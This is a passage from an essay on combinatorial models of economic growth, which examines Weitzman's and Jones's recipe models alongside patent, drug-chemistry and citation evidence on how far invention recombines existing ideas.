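Another problem is that L is part of the growth formula, so an economy with a larger population should grow faster forever. With the square-root production function and unchanged investment shares, four times as many workers would double the growth rate. The US population has more than quadrupled since 1900, yet growth in income per person has been remarkably steady over the past hundred years. Tsur and Zemel hold population constant, so this problem does not show up in their analysis.

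Population growth could offset the rising cost of ideas, as it does in the standard idea production function with φ below 1. If the cost of an idea rises in proportion to A^k, where A is the stock of ideas and k is above zero, and the population grows at rate n, then A grows at n/k in the long run. This version fits both steady growth and increasingly expensive ideas, but it needs a growing population, whereas growth in Weitzman's model can continue indefinitely with a constant one.

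### Do the combinations do any work?

Jones finds it disappointing and puzzling that in Weitzman's model "the combinatorics plays essentially no formal role in determining the growth rate". We can test this claim by removing the combinatorial explosion. Suppose each new idea made exactly two candidates possible, no matter how many ideas there were. With the exponential formula, a useful idea would then always cost 1.39c. Growth would still be exponential, but in Privileggi's example, with the same investment shares and the same floor, it would be about 1.3% a year instead of 1.6%. So Jones is right about the mathematics, since growth is steady even without the explosion, which adds only about 0.2 percentage points in this example.

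In Weitzman's defense, his main result is that combinations stop mattering in the long run. He set out to explain why the idea production function has the form it does, and if combinations still mattered in the long run, that would contradict his claim that processing limits growth.

Recombination also keeps researchers from running out of candidate ideas, which the long-run formula doesn't show. They would eventually use up a fixed pool, like the fish in Jones's pond, but in Weitzman's model every success adds new candidates. The supply lasts as long as each idea leads to somewhat more than one workable candidate, which is a much weaker requirement than a combinatorial explosion.

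Weitzman's model defines processing narrowly, as spending, and once candidates are plentiful, twice the money buys twice the processing. The model leaves out shortages of skilled people and experiments that take five years whatever the budget. The limit on processing also rises as the economy grows, so it limits how fast output can grow but not the level it can eventually reach.

Jones's model gives combinations a larger role by assuming that evaluating them takes few resources. Like Weitzman, Jones assumes that people can process only so much, but he applies the limit to ingredients, each of which doubles the number of recipes to evaluate. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if each evaluation used up resources, growth in Jones's model would slow down instead of staying steady, because the number of recipes would grow faster than any budget. Weitzman's assumption that evaluations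 use up resources is closer to what happens in a laboratory.

Weitzman's model is the less realistic of the two in how it values combinations. Every candidate combination has the same chance of success for the same spending, and every success adds exactly one idea to the stock, whether it is a slightly better candle or the first light bulb.

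## Does the number of combinations matter if most are worthless?

Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like chicken ice cream is a serious objection to counting them, since a trillion possible recipes are useless if all of them are bad. Jones answers it by giving each recipe its own value and assuming that people use only the best one they have found. Bad recipes then do no harm beyond the effort of testing them.

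### The best of many draws

The value of a recipe in Jones's model is its productivity, meaning how much a worker can produce with it. Each recipe's productivity is a separate random draw from one fixed distribution. K is the number of recipes that researchers have evaluated, Z_K is the highest productivity among them, and F̄(x) is the chance that a new draw is better than x. Jones proves that as K grows, the quantity

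K × F̄(Z_K)

settles into a stable distribution with a mean of 1. In words, the number of recipes evaluated so far, multiplied by the chance that the next one beats the current best, stays around 1, give or take some luck. After a million recipes, the next one has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being a new best. Weather records follow the same rule. If temperatures have no trend, the chance that today is the hottest of the last K days is one in K.

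This holds for any continuous distribution, but how much the best recipe improves depends on how quickly excellent draws become rare. For an exponential distribution, F̄(x) = e^(−x). Setting K × e^(−Z) equal to 1 gives Z = ln K, so the best draw is typically close to the natural logarithm of the number of recipes. With N ingredients, K is 2^N and the best draw is about 0.69N. Going from 20 to 40 ingredients raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, but the best draw only doubles, from 13.9 to 27.7. About one in a million of those trillion recipes is at least half as good as the best.

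Because good recipes are so rare, the productivity of the best one grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients, N, even though the number of possible recipes grows combinatorially. If N grows by 2% a year, so does the productivity of the best recipe.

A larger share of worthless recipes, such as chicken ice cream, makes little difference when there are many ingredients. Suppose only one recipe in a billion were useful. A billion is about 2^30, so this would have the same effect as removing 30 ingredients. With 40 ingredients, that would be a heavy loss, leaving about 1,000 useful recipes. With 4,000, it would lower the best draw by less than 1%, and it would not change the long-run growth rate. Akerlof's objection holds only if the useful share falls by at least half with each new ingredient, because then the number of useful recipes never grows.

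Patents show a similar contrast between the average result and the best one. *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (Fleming, 2001) found that experimenting with new components and combinations makes inventions less useful on average, but also makes their usefulness vary more. If people can ignore the failures, the greater variation may be worth the lower average.

### How quickly excellent recipes become rare

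Jones extends the result to the Weibull distribution, for which F̄(x) = e^(−x^β). A higher β (beta) means that excellent draws are rarer. The best draw then grows like N^(1/β), and its long-run growth rate is

g_N/β

where g_N is the growth rate of the number of ingredients. The exponential distribution is the case β = 1. A normal distribution behaves like β = 2, so 2% growth in ingredients gives 1% growth in productivity.

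The economist Samuel Kortum had earlier obtained steady growth without combinations by drawing ideas from a Pareto distribution. Its thick tail makes excellent draws less rare, so exponential growth in the number of draws is enough to keep growth steady. The table compares several distributions, including the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, and the Gompertz, which has an even thinner tail than the normal.

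| Distribution of recipe values | If the number of evaluated recipes grows exponentially | If the number of ingredients grows exponentially and K = 2^N |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Steady growth | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Lognormal | Growth rate falls to zero | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | Growth rate falls to zero | Steady growth at g_N |
| Normal | Growth rate falls to zero | Steady growth at g_N/2 |
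| Gompertz | Growth rate falls to zero | Growth rate falls to zero |

Combinatorial growth can therefore lead to fading, steady or accelerating progress, depending on the shape of the tail. Jones prefers thin tails because they are conventional and a Pareto tail seems a strong assumption. But nobody has measured the values of all possible recipes, and replacing a normal distribution with a lognormal one is enough to turn steady growth into explosive growth.

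In the full growth model, a fixed share of the population works in research, and these R researchers evaluate new ingredients at the rate

dN/dt = α R^λ N^φ

This looks like the idea production function, but φ now describes whether evaluating ingredients gets easier or harder as N grows, and α sets the scale. Jones assumes φ is below 1. If the population grows at rate n, the number of ingredients eventually grows at λn/(1−φ) and output per person at λn/(β(1−φ)). With λ = 1, φ = 0 and 1% population growth, output per person grows by 1% a year if recipe values are exponentially distributed and by 0.5% if they are normally distributed.

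To compare this with the idea production function, we can rewrite it in terms of productivity instead of ingredients. The exponent on productivity is then 1 − β(1−φ), which is 0 in the exponential example and −1 in the normal one. This exponent is below 1 whenever φ is below 1, so the model rules out the strong version of rising returns. A constant number of researchers would raise productivity by a smaller percentage each year, unlike in Weitzman's model.

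### Evaluating ingredients or evaluating recipes

With φ at zero and λ at 1, Jones lets each researcher evaluate the same number of new ingredients every year. The main difficulty is that this treats evaluating each ingredient as the same amount of work. Evaluating an ingredient means learning the productivity of every recipe that includes it, and the 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes while the 41st adds about a trillion.

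| Ingredients already evaluated | Typical best draw | Recipes added by the next ingredient | Time to check them at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 30 | 20.8 | 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 40 | 27.7 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 80 | 55.5 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^16 years |

If each researcher can evaluate only a fixed number of recipes a year, exponential growth in the number of researchers gives at most exponential growth in K. The logarithm of K then rises by the same amount each year, and so does the best draw. Suppose the number of evaluated recipes doubled every year, starting from the million that 20 ingredients allow. Productivity would rise by 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the 21st and 1% in the 81st, and its growth rate would keep falling toward zero.

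Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, and that people can dismiss chicken ice cream quickly. In chess, the possible lines of play also multiply combinatorially, yet grandmasters often find the move that a computer prefers after searching billions of positions. The number of good recipes also stays manageable. When a new ingredient doubles K, the expected number of new bests among the added recipes is

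1/(K+1) + 1/(K+2) + … + 1/(2K)

which is close to ln 2, or 0.69, however large K is. So a researcher who evaluates one ingredient a year has, on average, fewer than one new best recipe a year to work on.

This reply accounts for the effort of developing good recipes but not the effort of finding them. Someone who adds the 41st ingredient has to find that 0.69 of a recipe among a trillion others. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, make a similar calculation for 50 elements, which allow over a quadrillion combinations. Checking one a minute would take more than two billion years. Researchers would therefore have to skip nearly all the bad recipes without looking at them, because even dismissing each one quickly would take too long. Jones quotes Poincaré's remark that useless combinations never come to the inventor's mind, which would solve the problem if it were true of research in general.

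But researchers in the model can't know which recipes to skip, because each recipe's value is independent of the others and testing one reveals nothing about the next. Chess players can ignore most lines of play because what they have learned from other positions applies to the current one. Jones's defense therefore works only if the values of different recipes are related, and the model assumes they aren't.

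Jones also points out that research teams have grown and that patents combine more technologies than they used to, perhaps because evaluating the best recipes takes larger teams. In the model, this would mean that φ is below zero, which slows growth without stopping it. Even then, the effort needed to evaluate each new ingredient rises far less than it would if researchers had to evaluate every recipe. If φ is −1, going from 20 to 40 ingredients doubles the effort needed to evaluate one more ingredient, while the number of recipes that ingredient adds rises a millionfold.

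Steady growth also requires recipes to get longer without limit. If people could combine ingredients only in pairs, going from 20 to 40 ingredients would raise the number of recipes from 190 to 780 and the best draw from 5.2 to 6.7. Growth would then fade even if evaluating recipes took no resources. When a recipe can include any number of ingredients, the average one contains half of all those available. Some real products have very long recipes. Jones gives the example of the machines that make advanced computer chips, which combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers. Other recipes are short, and a new wheat variety may have only two parents.

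### When similar recipes have similar values

Jones leaves the case of related recipes to later research. Evolutionary biologists had already developed a model for this case, the NK landscape, to study how well and how quickly living things adapt. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) traces the model to work by Kauffman and Levin in 1987. Management researchers later used it to study how firms search for better designs.

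An NK landscape covers the same 2^N recipes as Jones's cookbook. Each recipe is a string of N yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include an ingredient. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) defines the value of a recipe as the average contribution of its choices, where each contribution depends on that choice's own setting and the settings of K other choices. K here measures how much the parts interact, not the number of recipes. It ranges from 0 to N−1, as *Toward a fitness landscape model of firms' IT-enabled dynamic capabilities* (2019) explains, and the landscape becomes more rugged as K rises.

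Search is easy if the ingredients don't interact. Researchers can start from any recipe with 40 possible ingredients, switch each ingredient in or out in turn, and keep the changes that help. After 41 trials they have found the best of a trillion recipes. At the other extreme, every ingredient affects how much every other contributes, so changing one changes all 40 contributions. The values of any two recipes are then independent, as Jones assumes, even if the recipes differ by only one ingredient. Researchers can be sure of finding the best recipe only by trying them all.

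On a rugged landscape, changing one ingredient at a time improves a recipe only until no single change helps. If there are 40 ingredients and each one's effect depends on all the others, a recipe has a 1-in-41 chance of being better than all 40 of its neighbors, so the search can stop at any of about 27 billion recipes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares this to climbing in fog. Walking uphill leads to the summit on Mount Fuji, but in the Alps it usually leads to a minor peak far below Mont Blanc.

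Jones expects the growth result to hold if the resemblance between recipes fades quickly as they share fewer ingredients. That may well be right, but the faster the resemblance fades, the less researchers learn from each trial about untried recipes, and the harder it is to avoid evaluating every recipe.

Now suppose the opposite, that ingredients don't interact and their contributions add up instead of averaging out. The best recipe then includes every ingredient that helps, so its value grows in proportion to N, as in Jones's exponential example. Researchers can find it with about N trials instead of 2^N, and evaluating one ingredient does take the same amount of work each time. But the combinations no longer matter, because growth comes from finding good ingredients one by one.

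Real technologies lie between these extremes, and designers have some control over where. MIT Sloan Management Review gives silicon as an example of strong interaction, since an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change its electrical resistance by a factor of more than 10,000. Designers can reduce interaction by using standard parts. Sony developed the Walkman from a library of interchangeable components, which made useful combinations fairly easy to find. But standard parts can also lower performance. Sun Microsystems built its workstations around standard processors, and for years they were slower than the more customized machines of its rival Apollo Computer. Sun eventually overtook Apollo when Apollo found it hard to keep improving its designs.

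### Can science guide the search?

When parts interact strongly, trying small changes is a poor way to find good combinations, but understanding why the parts interact may work better. In the 1980s, the Lord Corporation, an American manufacturer, was trying to make a damper with adjustable resistance, using fluids that thicken in an electric field. One of its engineers, Dave Carlson, calculated that even the best such fluid would be impractical, so nobody needed to test more of them. The company switched to fluids that respond to a magnetic field, and later used them in shock absorbers for cars and dampers that protect buildings from earthquakes.

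Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, used patents to test whether science generally helps in this way. They argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless ones and gives people a reason to continue after failures. If so, science should help most when inventors combine parts that interact strongly, because trial and error works worst for such combinations.

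Patent records provide rough measures of these things. Patent offices sort inventions into technology subclasses, which can stand for components. According to *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation* (2012), the study judged an invention's difficulty from how inventors had previously combined its subclasses, and tracked the use of science through citations to non-patent publications. The results supported Fleming and Sorenson's prediction that science is most valuable when components interact strongly. MIT Sloan Management Review, citing an earlier version of this research, reports that inventions from science-guided search are on average twice as important, judged by patent citations, as those that combine modular parts.

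This is fairly good evidence that inventors don't search at random, but the measures are open to question. Broekel (2019) objects in *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* that some combinations may be rare because nobody expects to sell them, rather than because they are hard to make work. Attorneys and patent examiners also add many of the citations, so a citation doesn't always mean the inventor knew of the earlier work. And inventors seldom patent combinations that fail, so it's hard to tell from patents how many bad combinations science helped them avoid.

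Felin and Singell think that combinatorial models of growth lack guidance of this kind. In the model of Koppl and colleagues, the odds of a combination depend on how many goods it contains but not on which ones, though they observe that the Wright brothers did not try to fly by combining locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds. Felin and Singell argue that inventors start with a theory of the problem, which makes a few combinations stand out. This would explain how people cope with so many possibilities, but it doesn't show that theories improve fast enough to keep up as the number of possible combinations doubles with each new good.

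Without a theory, researchers can still run many trials, but these are useful only if the tests are accurate. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, drug companies that screened huge collections of compounds were slow to find new drugs, partly because simple tests on cells did not accurately predict the effects in patients. Companies often had to run expensive clinical trials to discover that a drug didn't work. In Jones's model, researchers learn the exact productivity of every recipe they evaluate, so the model leaves out this problem too.

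### Do rising numbers of patents support the model?

Jones also defends the model by arguing that it fits the record of invention. With an exponential distribution, each new best recipe improves on the old one by the same amount on average, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. Steady growth therefore requires the number of improvements per year to keep rising. In Kortum's model, improvements are proportional to what already exists, so a constant number per year is enough.

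Kortum's prediction once seemed to match the data. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, and roughly the same number in 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise would imply an eightfold increase in the economic growth rate, which did not happen. Academic publications have also increased, by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

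Another possible explanation is that legal reforms and other changes may have encouraged people to patent more, making patent counts from different periods hard to compare. Jones tries to allow for this in two ways. First, between 1950 and 1990, mostly before the surge in patenting, the number of patents grew in 121 of 129 technology classes. Second, the economist Bryan Kelly and co-authors have used the text of patents to identify breakthroughs, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones. The number of breakthroughs per year rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century. Excluding computers and electronics, it still grew by 2% a year between 1950 and 2002.

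The breakthrough series is much less smooth than the model implies. It collapsed during the Second World War, was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while income per person grew at a fairly steady rate throughout the century. Jones attributes the mismatch to long delays and measurement problems. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the series a weak test of the model.

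Even a perfect count of new ideas would not show whether researchers can evaluate all the recipes. The number of researchers has also grown, and if each made the same number of ever-smaller improvements every year, the total number of new ideas would rise the same way without any combinations. The data are better evidence against Kortum's constant flow of large ideas than for Jones's account of where small ideas come from.

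The model also has an implication that doesn't fit the facts. If the best recipe is only slightly better than the second best, a firm that owns it can't charge much more than its competitors. In the exponential example, the expected lead is about 7% with 20 ingredients and less than 4% with 40, and it keeps shrinking as more are added. If profit margins depended on that lead, the reward for inventing would fall toward zero and growth would slow. Jones shows that steady growth would still be the best outcome for society, but acknowledges that we need a different theory of profits to explain how a market would deliver it.

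## How much of actual invention is recombination?

Wherever researchers have measured it, a large share of new inventions are combinations of things people already knew. The measured share depends heavily on the list of ingredients researchers use to check whether an invention contains only old ones. For drugs, the list comes from chemistry. For other inventions, researchers have used patent offices' classification systems, the wording of patents, or the works that scientific papers cite.

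### Drugs built from known chemical groups

The clearest measurement comes from the drug industry. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studied 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and 2010, most of which never reached the market. All were small-molecule drugs, compact compounds rather than large proteins such as antibodies. The study treats each drug as a combination of functional groups, which are clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule acts in the body. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has two of them attached to a ring of carbon atoms. An algorithm found 1,044 different groups across the drugs, and the average drug contained about five.

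Teng calls a drug novel if it contains a group that no earlier anti-allergic drug had. A recombination uses only known groups, but the firm had never combined them in one drug. A refinement reuses a set of groups that the firm had already combined.

| | 1990 | 2010 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Recombination | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Refinement | 12% | 10% | 8% |

In 35% of all new drugs, the firm recombined groups it had used before. In another 44%, it included at least one group that only other firms had used. Together, these make up 79%, but that total counts a combination as new even if a competitor had already made it. Without those cases, the share of recombinations falls to 65%.

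The share of novel drugs may also be overstated, because a group counts as novel even if chemists had used it for years in drugs for other diseases. The database is sparse before 1985, so some groups that look new in the early 1990s may be older, which would exaggerate the decline in novelty.

The more groups a firm knows, the more it tends to recombine its own rather than borrow from others. Teng found that the share of drugs that recombined a firm's own groups was about 16 percentage points higher at a firm with 77 groups than at a typical firm, with 23. Only part of this difference seems to arise because firms that have used many groups have fewer left to borrow, since the effect was much smaller when Teng simulated firms that picked groups at random. Firms seem to search among the ingredients they understand, which is the kind of guidance that Jones's model leaves out.

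### Why new ingredients are worth more

Novel drugs are becoming rarer, but among drugs that entered clinical trials, they were worth 183% more than refinements. Teng estimated these values from how the stock market responded to the patents. The premium over refinements was 95% for drugs that borrowed a group from another firm and 73% for drugs that recombined a firm's own groups. Later patents also cited the novel drugs more often.

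Teng's explanation is that a new group gives a firm both a drug and an ingredient for later drugs, while a recombination gives it only another drug. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015), in *New Ideas in Invention*, found a similar pattern in the text of nearly every US patent from 1836 to 2010. Inventions that built early on a new idea were more likely to lead to further inventions, even though new ideas are often raw and poorly understood at first.

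Investors may be paying the premium for protection from competition as well as for future discoveries, because drug firms often surround a promising group with broad patents. Teng's estimates are also imprecise. The margin of error around the premium for novel drugs is wide enough to include the premiums for both kinds of recombination.

The premium also applies only to drugs that reached clinical trials; among the rest, Teng found no clear difference in value between the three types. If novel drugs fail more often before trials, a firm deciding what to work on might gain nothing on average by choosing novel drugs. That would fit Fleming's finding that unfamiliar combinations are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness.

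Brian Uzzi and co-authors studied how scientific papers combine knowledge by looking at the works they cite. According to *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), they found that high-impact papers combine conventional knowledge with atypical knowledge. This evidence is only suggestive, because scientists can cite a work without using its ideas, and impact is not the same as usefulness.

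*The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* explains why unusual combinations might help in some cases and hurt in others. People who stay within a narrow field can miss what other fields offer. But noticing that something doesn't fit the accepted view may require knowing one field very well, and searching widely can make that harder.

### What would happen to growth without recombination?

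To estimate how much recombination contributes to growth, Teng fitted a model of competing firms to the drug data. Each firm in the model owns products and ingredients, and can either look for an ingredient it lacks or recombine the ones it has. Every new product replaces an existing one and improves on it by the same percentage, so growth is proportional to how often products are replaced.

In the fitted model, firms replace products at a rate of 9.9% a year, and recombination within firms accounts for 3.7 percentage points of this. When Teng makes this recombination impossibly expensive and lets firms adjust, the rate falls to 6.9%, so Teng concludes that recombination within firms provides 30% of growth. The rate falls by 3 points rather than 3.7 because products now last longer and earn more, which encourages firms to look for new ingredients instead.

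This estimate stays between 26% and 32% when Teng changes some of the facts the model has to match. But every version assumes that all new products are equally large improvements and novel drugs are worth more only because of what firms can do with the new ingredient later. If new ingredients also make better drugs, recombination contributes less to growth than the model implies.

A second version of the model distinguishes ingredients that are new to the world from those that are new only to the firm. If firms can't recombine their own ingredients or those of others, the replacement rate immediately drops by about 80%, from 9.3% to 1.7%. This mostly restates the data, since roughly 80% of new products in the model start out as recombinations.

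Growth then falls to zero in the long run, but this follows from an assumption. When a firm's search for an ingredient succeeds, the chance that the ingredient is new to the world is

(1 + I)^(−6)

where I measures how many ingredients firms have already discovered. I starts at 0.23, which gives a chance of 29%. By the time I reaches 1, the chance is below 2%, and it keeps falling toward zero. An economy that can't recombine must therefore stop growing eventually. Teng chose the exponent to match the decline in new groups over 20 years, which is weak evidence about what happens over 200.

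The model's policy implications also depend on this assumption. In the model, rewarding novel drugs raises growth only for a while, because firms eventually stop finding them, whereas rewarding recombination raises it permanently. Teng acknowledges that combining known groups may be one way to discover new ones. If so, recombination could replenish the supply, and firms might never stop finding novel drugs.

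### Two centuries of US patents

Patents cover a much wider range of inventions than drugs. Youn and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, treating the Patent Office's roughly 161,000 technology codes as the ingredients of inventions. One code covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one, and the share has since fallen to about 12%.

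About 60% of new patents have a combination of technology codes that no earlier patent had, and this share has stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries. But new codes have appeared much more slowly since about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies.

Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas also studied US patents, and Jones considers their work the best evidence so far that combinations matter. They found that half of the patents in the 1800s combined older technologies in a new way, compared with over three quarters in recent decades. Over 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

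These two studies disagree about the trend. More recently, Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Mega Firms and Recent Trends in the U.S. Innovation*, looked for patents that were the first to pair two of about 7,200 technology groups. The share of such patents fell for almost two decades and has risen since the mid-2000s. In the 1990s, most of them joined two kinds of information technology. Later ones more often joined information technology with something else, as when Nike put wireless transmitters into shoes and clothing in 2006. Part of the earlier decline may come from the data, which start in 1976. A pair that inventors had last used in 1950 would look new when it reappeared, which would make the early years seem more inventive than they were. Braguinsky and colleagues reduce this problem by using the first few years only to record which pairs already existed.

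In *Inventing modern invention*, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues measured the share of new combinations on the same patents using two lists of ingredients. With 474 broad classes, about 4% to 10% of the combinations were new, depending on the year. With more than 150,000 detailed codes, about 45% to 80% were new.

| Study | Ingredients | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng | 1,044 chemical groups | Known groups that the firm had not combined before | 79% of drugs |
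| Youn and colleagues | About 161,000 patent codes | A set of codes that no earlier patent had | About 60% of patents, with no trend |
| Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas | Patent technology classes | A new combination of existing technologies | 50% of patents, rising to over 75% |
| Braguinsky and colleagues | About 7,200 patent groups | The first patent to pair two groups | Falling share, then rising since the mid-2000s |
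| Hartog and colleagues | 474 broad classes | Classes that no earlier patent had combined | About 4–10% of combinations |
| Hartog and colleagues | Over 150,000 detailed codes | Codes that no earlier patent had combined | About 45–80% of combinations |

### Who decides what an ingredient is?

Patent examiners choose the codes to help them check whether an invention is new, and economists later use them to represent the ideas that inventions combine. When the Patent Office adds a code, it also assigns it to older patents that fit. This keeps the categories consistent, but it means that a technology can be dated to long before its code was created. Some of the slowdown in new codes since 1870 could come from this practice, and some from recent technologies that don't have their own codes yet.

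The codes also cover only what is new about an invention, not everything it uses, so a patent with a single code may still combine many familiar parts. Conversely, if examiners have become more thorough over time and assign more codes, patents will look more like combinations even if inventors work the same way as before.

The categories are also a poor guide to how important a combination is. Youn and colleagues give the example of the patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. Twenty of the patent's 24 codes belong to the same class, so by this measure one of the best-known breakthroughs in biology combined mostly closely related things.

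Functional groups have a firmer basis than patent codes, but treating them as the basic ingredients is still arbitrary, since they are themselves combinations of atoms. If Teng had used atoms as ingredients, hardly any drug would count as novel, because chemists have long known the relevant elements. Using whole molecules would have made every new molecule novel. Teng's method also ignores the carbon backbone that holds the groups in place, so it classifies a drug with a new backbone and familiar groups as a refinement.

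Almost any invention counts as a recombination if the ingredients are small enough, just as every new book recombines old letters. Defined that way, the claim that new ideas combine old ones is true but doesn't explain how invention works. The claim is informative only when researchers fix the ingredients in advance and some inventions could fail to count as recombinations, as 13% of the drugs in Teng's study did.

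Even then, we would expect a large share of new combinations by chance. The 1,044 groups allow about ten trillion sets of five, so a chemist who picked five known groups at random would almost certainly get a set nobody had tried, whether or not the molecule was useful. The share of recombinations can therefore be high even if good combinations are rare.

### Has recombination made invention more productive?

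Recombination's share can rise just because novelty is declining. Teng describes the number of new anti-allergic drugs as roughly stable, with recombination making up for the loss of novel drugs. But by the paper's own averages, firms patented 697 drugs a year in 1990–1995 and 526 in 2006–2010, a fall of about a quarter. Recombination's share rose by about a fifth between 1990 and 2010, so the yearly number of recombined drugs probably didn't rise, even though the number of known groups, and with it the number of possible combinations, grew throughout.

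The number of firms patenting such drugs also rose, from 116 to 158, so the average firm's output fell from about six drugs a year to just over three. This suggests that something other than a shortage of combinations held firms back. It doesn't measure research productivity, though, because Teng has no detailed data on what firms spent on anti-allergic drugs.

The pattern is similar across firms. A firm that knew twice as many groups as another patented about twice as many drugs over the next five years, although it could make far more than twice as many combinations. A firm that knew 46 groups instead of 23, for example, could make about four times as many pairs and eight million times as many subsets. Firms that know more groups probably also spend more on research, so the benefit of knowing more groups may be even smaller.

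In Teng's model, a firm with twice as many ingredients produces about 65% more recombinations for the same research spending. This resembles the weak version of rising returns, but within a single firm. It doesn't make the whole economy accelerate, because firms lose 15% of their ingredients to obsolescence each year, which keeps the typical firm's stock from growing without limit. Teng didn't measure the 65% directly, but inferred it mainly from how unevenly firms share the known groups and from the extra value of novel drugs.

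Patent history suggests that the number of new combinations depends partly on how people organize research. Hartog and colleagues found a surge in new combinations between about 1920 and 1950, across all kinds of technology. New codes had been scarce for decades by then, so a sudden supply of new technologies to combine is an unlikely cause. But inventors and the way they worked had changed by the 1940s. Engineers made up 25% of inventors but only 0.7% of the US workforce, and teams in firms and industrial research labs had largely replaced family members inventing together. Teams in labs were more likely than independent teams to produce new combinations of broad classes. The timing doesn't prove that labs caused the surge, though, and by the last quarter of the century independent teams produced such combinations more often than teams in firms.

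## What limits how many ideas can be worked through?

Weitzman's model treats processing simply as spending. In practice, processing includes several kinds of work, and money speeds up some of them much more than others. Someone has to know enough to see that two ideas might fit together. Someone has to test the combination and judge whether the result is right and matters. Other people then have to notice it, understand it and use it.

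### Knowing enough to see a combination

People rarely combine ideas they have never heard of. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2009; not the Charles Jones of the recipe model) argues that this becomes a bigger obstacle as knowledge accumulates, because each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, but both reduce what one person can do, which makes research rely more on teams and lowers growth. He finds that inventors have become older at their first patent and that their teams have grown.

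This burden can cancel the advantage of having more ideas to combine. Suppose a researcher can learn 100 ideas in a career, which form 4,950 pairs. That is every pair in a field with 100 ideas, but only about one in 10,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs in a field with 10,000 ideas. Teams get some of the advantage back. Two people who know different sets of 100 ideas can consider 9,900 pairs if they work separately and 19,900 if they work together, provided they can explain their ideas to each other.

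The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that the burden of knowledge is why research has become less productive. It may instead be getting harder to turn ideas into products, or scientific institutions may be wasting the extra resources they get. People also don't have to learn everything their predecessors learned. Physics students, for example, learn Newton's mechanics from a textbook rather than from his original Latin. So the burden depends on whether people condense old knowledge as fast as they add new knowledge. The rising age at which inventors get their first patent suggests that they don't, though inventors might also start later for other reasons, such as longer degree programs.

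### Attention in crowded fields

Ideas also have to reach people who could build on them. Chu and Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) and found that new work has more trouble getting noticed when a field publishes more. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

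Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge new ones by how they relate to famous ones, which discourages authors from straying far from the famous work. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention, so none of them spreads gradually through the field. Even veteran researchers cite the famous papers more as their field grows.

They also estimate how many papers are disruptive, which roughly means that later authors cite them without also citing the earlier work they built on. The last column of the table shows these estimates multiplied by the number of papers.

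| Papers in the field that year | Share that are disruptive | Share among the most disruptive 5% of papers | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply as a field grows, but their number still rises. With a hundred times as many papers, a field produces roughly seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If papers stand in for research effort, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.4 in the idea production function. This is a large loss, but it falls short of the stagnation Chu and Evans warn about. It's also uncertain whether size causes the decline, since large fields tend to be old and may have used up their best ideas. Chu and Evans find that size matters even after they allow for the passage of time, but acknowledge they can't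 rule out other explanations.

### How long testing takes

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how long testing can take even when the idea comes quickly. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to arrive at a candidate drug, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. After that, its chief executive told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026).

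Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019. It later gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in patients who took 60 milligrams daily and fell by 20 milliliters in those on placebo. In September 2026, Insilico announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval.

The company's timetable allows about 26 months to recruit 320 patients at about 50 sites and 12 months to treat the last of them. It then allows one month to produce initial results, three months to apply for approval and six for regulators to decide. If everything goes well, approval will come in September 2030, four years after the first dose and almost eleven years after Insilico identified the protein. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved at most about a year and a half, or 14%, of those eleven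 years.

Only part of the remaining time is a biological limit. Patients have to take the drug for a year because the disease is slow and a shorter trial would reveal less about it. But using more hospitals could speed up recruitment, and regulators could decide sooner. Weitzman treats processing an idea as a matter of spending, which describes recruitment fairly well but is a poor description of the year of treatment.

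### When one slow stage holds up the rest

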